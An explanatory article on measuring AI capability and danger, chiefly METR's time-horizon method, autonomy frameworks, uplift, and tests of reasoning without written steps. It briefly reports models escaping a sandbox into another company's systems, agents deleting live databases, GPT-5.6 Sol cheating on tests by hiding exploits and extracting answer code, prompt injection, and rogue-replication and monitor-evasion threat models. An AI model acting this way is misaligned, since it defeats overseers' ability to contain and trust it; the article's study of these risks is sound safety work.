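# Measuring AI capability and access: what reasoning, planning, speed, breadth and tools tell us about danger

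## What capability means, and why it is not the same as danger

The *capability* of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to do its best, whether or not it normally would. Companies, governments and independent laboratories measure the capabilities of new AI models to find out what the models are good for and what harm could come of them. A separate kind of test, the dangerous-capability evaluation, checks whether a model can carry out a specified harmful task, such as breaking into a computer network, or help a person do so.

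Capability results measure at best one part of danger. A system that can plan an intrusion does no damage while it has no network connection and nobody asks it to carry one out, and a much weaker system can wreck a company's records if someone gives it the password to the live database. Harm depends on what a system can work out, how long a task it can complete, how fast and how widely it works, what it can access, and what it, or the person directing it, is trying to do.

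### From a language model to an agent

Most of the systems discussed here are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to take in text and produce more of it. On its own, such a model can only write, so it may draft an email, but a person has to send it. An *AI agent* is a language model run in a loop, with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. A *tool* is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself, such as a web search, a command line or a payment service. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and feeds results back to it.

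Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a fault in a program. The scaffold sends the model the request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a short structured request to open a certain file. The scaffold opens the file and adds its contents to the record so far. The model reads the whole record, then writes a request to change a line and run the tests. The tests fail, the scaffold adds the error message to the record, and the model tries another change. The loop ends when the model writes that it has finished, when the budget runs out or when someone stops it. The model only produces text, which the scaffold turns into action, so a model that is harmless in one scaffold can have serious effects in another.

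Lassiter and Bent (2026) complain in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. OpenAI's definition stresses the independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic's stresses the model's control over its own process and its use of tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. The lack of an agreed definition does little harm when measuring danger, provided that whoever reports a result also reports which model, scaffold and tools produced it.

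### What a system can do, tends to do and can touch

Capability is hard to observe. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, notes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) that the same model performs very differently with different prompts, tools, scaffolds, time limits and users. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model's best performance in a test, through prompts, tools, budget or training. A model may fail a test because it cannot do the task or because the testers did not find the way to make it. A success is stronger evidence, as long as the model did not cheat. Most capability results are therefore better read as the minimum a model can do than as its limit.

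*Disposition*, which many researchers call propensity, is what a system tends to do when left to choose. Researchers testing capability tell the model to try, but when testing disposition they have to leave the choice open. They also have to rule out the possibility that the model behaved well only because it was unable to behave badly. To do this, *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent tools that supply a dangerous capability. Each scenario also gives the agent a workplace role and a concrete objective that it could achieve by using those tools. Since the tools do the difficult part, the result shows whether the agent chooses to use them.

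The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need both abilities such as evading oversight and executing long-term plans, and a propensity to use those abilities in ways that lead to loss of control. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. The report attributes their disagreement to differing expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and how people will deploy them, and a capability score bears on only the first of these.

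Deployment gives a system *reach*, which is what it can affect through its tools, accounts, networks and machines. Operators and users grant some of it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can open a user's Google Drive only if the user switches on a dedicated tool, a browser tool with the login details, or a code tool with the right access tokens. An agent can also obtain reach through its own actions. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models got out of a *sandbox* (a closed computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside) and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An operator can list granted reach in advance, but obtained reach depends on how capable the agent is, so reach and capability are not fully independent.

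Harm then comes about in two main ways. *Misuse* is harm done because a person directs a system to do it. *Misalignment* is a system pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers or users did not intend. In CSIS's example, a model that helps a criminal as instructed is dangerous without being misaligned, while a model that breaks rules in an attempt to be helpful is misaligned but may do no damage. Some cases, such as prompt injection, don't fit neatly into either category. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or document, and an agent working for an innocent user follows them. Stein counts this as misuse and points out that the agent needs two kinds of access, one to the planted text and one to a tool for acting on it, such as a tool that sends email or cryptocurrency.

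Agents also need access to cause harm by mistake. Agents have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which they could do because they had tools for irreversible actions. According to Stein, the underlying model determines how much an agent tends to misbehave, and its tools determine whether that tendency leads to a harmful act. An agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user, but someone else has to take any further action.

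### Autonomy as a setting

Stein, drawing on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, divides an agent's power to act into goal complexity, action space and autonomy. This division is useful because each part has a different cause. *Goal complexity*, the ability to break a high-level objective into steps and adapt the plan over a long period, comes from the model and its memory. The *action space*, the set of actions an agent can take, comes from its tools. *Autonomy*, the ability to work without outside direction, comes from configuration. The voice assistants Alexa and Siri return to the user at most steps because their makers set them up that way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can take many steps from one prompt and has a mode that skips requests for permission.

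Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions: autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change within its environment with how consequential that environment is, on a scale from zero to five. An agent that can take a few limited actions in the physical world scores three, as does an agent with considerably more influence whose proposals take effect only when people carry them out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the numbers as rough heuristics, but they show that the same model's profile can vary hugely with its environment and tools, so a danger rating attached only to a model's name is incomplete.

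That autonomy is a setting may sound odd, since the word suggests something a system either has or lacks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the case by holding everything else fixed. They imagine one agent with one model, one set of tools, one computer and one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and they vary only the part the user plays:

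- As operator, the user plans the work, and the agent offers search queries and summaries.
- As collaborator, the user shares the plan with the agent and splits the tasks.
- As consultant, the user gives feedback while the agent plans and does the work.
- As approver, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear.
- As observer, the user can watch the activity log but cannot steer.

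They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to carry out an intended action. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can call only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for its user's opinion has high agency and little autonomy.

Lassiter and Bent conclude from this that capability benchmarks do not measure autonomy, and that a test of autonomy should record how much the agent involves its user. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the idea to governance by defining five levels of capability. An agent's level informs how much autonomy its operators allow it, but does not determine the amount.

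Capability and autonomy are not fully separate. Long unsupervised work takes competence, so a weak agent left alone for a day will do little useful work. Developers can decide how much autonomy to grant, but those limits depend on the barriers that enforce them, and a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around them.

### Breadth and speed

Another division leaves out tools and separates autonomy, *generality* (the breadth of tasks a system can do) and *intelligence* (competence within a domain). AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is highly intelligent in one narrow domain but is neither general nor autonomous. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be both autonomous and intelligent, but it would still pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it could only drive. On this view, systems with all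 three properties are the hardest to control.

This is a persuasive account of loss of control, but it works less well for misuse, because a narrow system that excelled at breaking into computers would be a serious weapon in human hands. It also fails to separate access from autonomy. It counts confining an agent to a sandbox as limiting the agent's autonomy, although in Stein's terms the sandbox shrinks its action space.

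The idea that breadth is central to intelligence has an older and more exact form. Having surveyed dozens of informal definitions, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which might be a game, a puzzle or anything else that returns rewards for actions. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds one. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards across all the environments in E, giving more weight to simpler ones. Each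 additional bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth and one with a twenty-bit description about a millionth.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine built to play chess, scores very low on this measure. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess is only one environment, its weight is small because it is fairly complex, and the machine is useless in all the others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward in the past would score higher. Nobody can run the test as written, because no procedure computes K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) was an attempt to derive a usable test from it.

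The formula omits things that matter for judging danger. The environment supplies the rewards, so the sum does not describe what an agent would pursue if left to choose. The agent and environment take turns, and the sum does not count how long the agent takes to move. A specialised attack program might score as poorly as Deep Blue and still do great damage in the one environment it was built for.

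The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways in which a system might surpass human minds. As a reading-group guide, *Superintelligence 5*, summarizes them, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work that divides into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the others, though in the short run they suit different tasks. The guide gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one.

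The distinction between speed and skill is useful even for agents well below superintelligence. A moderately skilled agent that acts in seconds, or runs as a thousand copies, can attack many targets before a more skilled but slower attacker has chosen one. An agent's *speed* covers both how fast it acts and how many copies run at once. It does not include how quickly new models improve on old ones, which is the pace of progress.

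### The distance to harm

These schemes all describe the AI system, whereas Musheno's CSIS analysis starts from a particular person or group and a particular harm. It defines a gate as the point beyond which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. The actor climbs towards the gate on a ladder made of what they already have, such as expertise, money, materials, staff, infrastructure or an audience. AI can add rungs by writing code, drawing up plans or troubleshooting failures, and the quantity to measure is the distance left to the gate. The gate's height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

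The same model poses different risks depending on who uses it. It may explain uranium enrichment to anyone, but it doesn't supply centrifuges or fissile material, so an ordinary person remains about as far from a weapon as before. The explanation could help a state with reactors and trained physicists more, since technical know-how may be one of the few things it lacks. Researchers therefore try to measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they have. An uplift evaluation should name the outcome, the actor and the bottleneck that the model weakens. It should also state how the model changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether defenders gain from the same capability.

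However, rungs have no common unit, and testers seldom know what a real attacker already has. They also cannot safely reproduce a classified network or an advanced laboratory. If nobody is directing an AI agent towards the harm, the agent itself is the actor, and its starting rungs are the tools and accounts its operators gave it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also reject the simple view that more capable AI means greater danger. They treat capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards as separate conditions for harm by a system acting on its own. They do not present this list as universal, because people can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy.

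If the conditions combine in this way, increasing one may change nothing while another is missing. A model that writes better propaganda is of little use to someone without an audience, and a faster agent's speed doesn't help while it waits for a human signature. The missing or scarcest condition is the limiting factor, and it may lie in the model, its tools or a person's purposes. Intent belongs to the person in a case of misuse and corresponds to the system's disposition in a case of misalignment. The question for any test result or incident is therefore whether the limiting factor was skill, speed, breadth, access or intent.

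## Planning and coding measured by length of task: METR's time horizon

Skill at long tasks can be the limiting factor in both misuse and misalignment. An agent that writes good code for ten minutes and then loses track of its plan cannot run a large intrusion by itself or keep itself running for long outside its developer's control. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures this skill with a *time horizon*. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that METR predicts the agent will complete with a stated probability, usually 50%.

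The measure is popular largely because its unit, time, is familiar. Nearly everyone has a sense of what a morning's work is, whereas a score of 70% on a coding test means little to an outsider.

### From timed tasks to a curve

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions, a place to submit an answer and a program that scores it. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds. The newsletter Understanding AI describes one of the longer tasks, which is to speed up a trading program by writing custom code for graphics processors without changing what the program does. This takes a human programmer about eight hours.

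A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

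METR then hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and times them on the tasks. It gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people attempt a typical task. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. For times of one, one and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is more than three.

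METR next puts the model in a scaffold to make it an agent and adjusts the setup on a small practice set of tasks, a step called elicitation. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. A run ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Reviewers check suspicious successes and rescore a run as a failure if the agent cheated.

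Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's passes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original model as

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here p(t) is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person t minutes, and p/(1 − p) are the odds of success. α is higher for a more capable agent, and β is the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length adds one to log₂ t, which subtracts β from the logarithm of the odds. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so near-duplicates do not dominate the result.

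To find the horizon for a success rate q, METR looks for the task length at which the curve crosses q:

$$h_q = 2^{\left(\alpha - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

The horizon at 50% success is 2 to the power α/β, because the odds are even and their logarithm is zero. At 80%, the odds are four to one, their logarithm is about 1.39, and the horizon is shorter by 1.39/β doublings.

### A worked example: GPT-5

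OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, which relays the figures from METR's report (tdo, 2025). These two numbers determine the whole curve. The 50% horizon, 137 minutes, is 5.5 times the 80% horizon, or 2.45 doublings. Dividing 1.39, the log-odds of 80% success, by 2.45 gives a slope β of about 0.56, which makes α about 4.0.

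A one-hour task is 1.19 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Multiplying 1.19 by the slope gives a log-odds of 0.67, which means odds of about two to one, or a predicted success rate of 66%. An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer than the horizon, and the same calculation gives 26%. The curve reaches 99% only for tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

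A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length will often succeed at some of them every time and fail others every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If someone ran an agent six times on an eight-hour task, with an independent 26% chance of success each time, at least one run would succeed 84% of the time. The real figure must be lower, because an agent that fails such a task once will often fail it every time.

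The 26% figure is also more sensitive to the shape of the curve than the horizon is. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a website's mathematical programming puzzles and compares it with the assumption that the chance of success decays exponentially with the time humans need. The two methods rank the models in nearly the same order and give similar horizons. But an exponential curve through GPT-5's 50% point would put its success on eight-hour tasks at only 9%, rather than 26%. That difference matters a great deal for a harm that needs just one long task to succeed, and we can't tell from the 50% horizon alone which figure is closer to the truth.

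### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in a paper on AI's ability to complete long tasks. GPT-2, from 2019, could manage tasks of about two seconds. Across models released since then, the 50% horizon had doubled roughly every seven months, and the newest models at the time suggested a faster pace of about four months, as METR recalls in its later report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months and by a factor of eight if it doubles every four.

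METR expects the growth to be exponential because an exponential curve fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. An S-shaped curve also looks exponential before it levels off, so METR has no good way to estimate a ceiling until growth starts to slow, and it has seen no sign of slowing.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had times measured from people doing them. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. But GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours, although the model had not changed. The two versions share 155 tasks, so their general agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical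 reanalysis, warns against treating them as independent replications for this reason.

The models soon outgrew the larger collection too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast as much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, since METR had already estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The collection had so few long tasks that METR could barely distinguish a very good agent from a slightly better one.

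Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached the limit of what the task collection could measure. METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. On 8 May 2026 METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

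A model's tendency to cheat can make its time horizon even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these runs. Counting them as failures may understate what the model could have done honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. The cheating also showed skill at finding weaknesses in a computer environment, which an ordinary coding score would not measure.

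To address the shortage of long tasks, METR published an update with much longer ones on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year. This fits the earlier results reasonably well, since a 12-hour horizon doubling every 3.6 months would reach 40 hours in a little over six months.

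| Model | METR's result published | Tasks used | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 170 | 1 h 32 min | tdo |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 170 | 2 h 17 min | tdo |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 170 | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 170 | about 5 h | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 228 | about 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) | Cotra |
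| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 228 | at least 16 h (8.5 to 55 h) | Metavert |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | new, longer set | about a working week | Faisal |

When two results come from different sets of tasks, part of the difference between them is due to the tasks, as GPT-5's 55% revision showed. The trend over the whole period is therefore more reliable than the gap between two neighbouring rows.

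### Tasks that no program can score

Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that require judgment, chosen because they bear on whether AI could automate AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments that September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

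On the design task, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal. Some of the remaining gap may arise because METR's staff know what their organisation needs and has already tried, and a model working from written instructions lacks that context. But Claude Mythos 5 showed similar weaknesses when METR (2026) gave it an open-ended research task in June, making poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

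One likely cause is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can check each attempt immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and longtime critic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

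How reassuring this is depends on the harm. An attacker can usually tell at once whether an exploit has opened a system, so weak judgment is less of an obstacle there than in research. METR also has too few judgment tasks to estimate a growth rate like the one for coding.

### What the hours mean

According to METR, the hours in a time horizon describe how difficult a task is for a person, and it is a mistake to read a two-hour horizon as two hours of unattended work, as people often do. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. They take fewer actions, often writing in one go what a programmer would write and revise, and many produce code much faster than a person could. The overseers of a harmful agent would therefore usually have much less than eight hours to notice it doing an eight-hour task. The horizon also doesn't reflect how many copies of the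 agent run at once, so it is a poor guide to how fast a widespread attack could proceed.

The people in METR's trials also come to each task without background, as a new employee or a freelancer would, and METR thinks they probably take longer than a professional who already knows the code. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not correspond to a day's work by an experienced employee.

Nguyen and Fithian find that METR used an expert's estimate of the human time for 29% of the 228 tasks, because too few people had succeeded or METR could not get a valid measurement. Long tasks depend on estimates more than short ones do, because paying several professionals to spend two days on the same problem is expensive. Most of the human times in the November 2026 set are estimates.

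Uncertainty in the human times affects the estimated horizons more than the estimated pace of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. If METR's times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too high or too low. Accounting for the people who tried and failed, whom METR leaves out of its average, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which doesn't change the doubling time. However, METR may have used more skilled people for its harder tasks, which would distort long tasks more than short ones and could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR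 for the data needed to check.

The choice of tasks is also open to criticism. *How to game the METR plot*, written when the decisive range held only 14 tasks, argues that solving one or two more of them could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning jobs, the kinds of work AI companies train their models to do. That training would make models improve faster at METR's tasks than at everything else, even if no company were trying to improve its position on the chart. The larger collections reduce the effect of a single task, but they still consist mainly of work in the same fields.

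METR concedes much of this. It reports similar exponential growth in several other domains but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's tasks on 16 factors that make work messier, as a review on emptysqua.re notes, and found that agents succeeded less often on the messier ones. In later work, METR found that performance drops substantially when reviewers judge a solution as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, since a program can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to colleagues. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) goes further and argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show METR's chart to be badly misleading about present abilities.

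These objections mostly suggest that the time horizon overstates what an agent can do in an ordinary job. Not all of them apply to harmful uses, because a stolen program or a broken lock does not have to meet a colleague's standards, and someone planning harm can pick the cleanest tasks available.

### Are equal multiples equal steps?

METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. On its chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's public data. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve f that can be steep in some places and flat in others but never falls:

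$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The letter j labels the AI model. Each model has its own ability α, but all models share the same slope β and curve f. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted the curve to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest, to guard against fitting noise in the data. They also built a fuller version that gives each task its own difficulty, based partly on its human time and partly on its family. Both versions scored better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

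The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For an AI model, a typical half-hour task in the collection is therefore not much harder than a two-minute one. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The correction makes the most difference to models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are now old. Some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For recent models the correction is small, at least within the range of lengths covered by the 228 tasks.

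Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results supports METR's chart. Their fuller version estimates each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates almost match METR's published horizons, and they are closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons are. The chart seems to track something real about the models' ability at software tasks, even though hours are not quite the right unit for it. Some broader measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, do not use human time at all.

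The finding has more serious consequences for the future of the chart. Tasks that take a week or a month may not continue the straight line. If the curve has another flat stretch somewhere beyond 30 hours, the horizon could rise sharply with little real improvement in the models. If it has a steep stretch, the horizon could stall while models keep improving. In some fields, human time hardly predicts difficulty. METR found this with video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues found it across a broad range of economically relevant work. A new set of longer tasks therefore needs its own test of whether human time still predicts difficulty for AI models.

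### From a horizon to a judgment about risk

The horizon measures only skill, but METR has made it central to an argument about catastrophic risk. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR asked whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within the following six months in either of two ways. One was *AI R&D automation*, in which AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was *rogue replication*, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people and evade attempts to shut them down. METR sees both as precursors to an AI takeover and thinks the risk of a takeover is probably low as long as models can do neither.

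METR first checked that the model was in line with earlier trends. The model's 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes lay between what the seven-month and four-month trends predicted. METR also looked for reasons this estimate might be too low. Counting cheating runs as successes raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes, and removing seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Two other scaffolds did worse than METR's own, and letting the agent use more than five million tokens on a task helped only modestly. None of these changes was large enough to affect the conclusion.

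METR then projected the trend forward to April 2026. It resampled its data many times, and each sample gave a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models and a slightly different time horizon for this one. Because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release, METR started the projection from that earlier date. It took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting projections as its worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought that most other reasonable projection methods would give less than 20 hours.

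Finally, METR compared that figure with what each danger would require. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half the time on longer jobs, such as rebuilding an old video game just by playing it. Its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so it would also fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. For AI research, METR pointed out that checking and correcting an agent's code in detail takes more than a tenth as long as writing it, at least in some areas. If people still have to do that checking, they cannot work ten times faster, however quickly the agent writes. For rogue replication, an agent would have to operate reliably for long periods while police and fraud investigators tried to find it. METR added that agents usually do worse in the real world than on benchmarks. Some that could solve hour-long coding problems had made disastrous mistakes when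 stocking a vending machine. METR concluded that the risk of takeover from these models over the six months was very low.

This is a careful argument, but the time horizon is only part of it. No formula converts hours into the ability to replicate or to automate research, so METR had to judge how much ability each would take. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it did not verify, for example that training had not taught the model to hide its abilities. It left out misuse, the model's alignment and most forms of sabotage inside an AI company. The gap on sabotage is notable because an agent with access to important systems might not need a long horizon to damage them.

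Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the projected 13 hours in February 2026, and the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview passed it by May. The comparison is inexact because the projection concerned OpenAI, while both of these models came from Anthropic, and because METR measured them on the larger task collection that had raised GPT-5's score by 55%. Still, a competitor roughly matched the worst case projected for OpenAI on much the same schedule, which suggests that the projection left little room for faster progress than expected.

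METR's view of how capable a model must be to pose these dangers has so far held up better than the projection. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably still could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It could not base that judgment on a time horizon, because the 38 tasks it ran, among its hardest in software, were not hard enough to establish an upper limit. It relied in part on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, twice the 20-hour bound in the Codex-Max report, so METR can no longer offer a horizon below that bound as reassurance. By November it was using internal company data to study directly how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic.

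## Reasoning without written steps: tests of GPT-6 Astra

In METR's tests, an agent can write text while it works, up to its token limit. Much of that text is *chain of thought*, in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. For example, to find the number of days between two dates, a model might count the days left in the first month, add the months in between, and then correct its total because it missed a leap year. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason this way.

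Writing out steps helps because a language model produces one token at a time, and each token comes from a pass through a limited number of layers. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than one pass allows, the model can write down intermediate results and use them in later passes.

When a model has to write down its plan, people or other AI models can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a unique opportunity for safety because overseers can look for an intention to misbehave, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Actions alone are often ambiguous. An agent that copies a database may be making a backup or stealing the data, and its reasoning may show which. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions,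 and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor.

A model's written reasoning matters most for detecting misalignment. When someone misuses a model, their instructions often reveal the harmful purpose, but a misaligned model's purpose may appear only in its own reasoning. Monitoring the written reasoning offers less protection if the model can reason without writing it down, so researchers have begun to measure how hard a problem a model can solve when it must answer immediately.

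### The Think Fast suite

Think Fast is a collection of tests of how well a model reasons without written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a post by the team behind the tests, reports GPT-6 Astra's results from September 2026, within days of the model's release ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). In 31 of the 37 benchmarks the team used, the whole answer is a single token, such as a letter or a number. The other six require longer answers, such as a computer program, which let the model do some reasoning as it writes.

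The tasks cover mathematics and science, abstract patterns, puzzles, language, strategy, programming and the detection of sabotage by other AI systems. Each problem has an estimated human completion time, so the team can fit a time horizon as METR does. Every benchmark has equal weight, so one with 5,250 questions doesn't outweigh one with 36. The fit also accounts for lucky guesses and errors in the human times.

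The instructions told Astra to give its final answer as the very first token: "Do not plan, do not verify, do not reconsider". Astra complied almost perfectly and produced no reasoning tokens. Its scores were at least as high as those of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. But the gains were very uneven:

| Task, answered at once | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
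|---|---|---|
| Questions about cause and effect | 44% | 100% |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Abstract grid patterns (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The comparison slightly favours Astra, because the team gave it, but not the other models, a prompt that helped draw out immediate answers. The team doubts this matters much, and a better prompt seems unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

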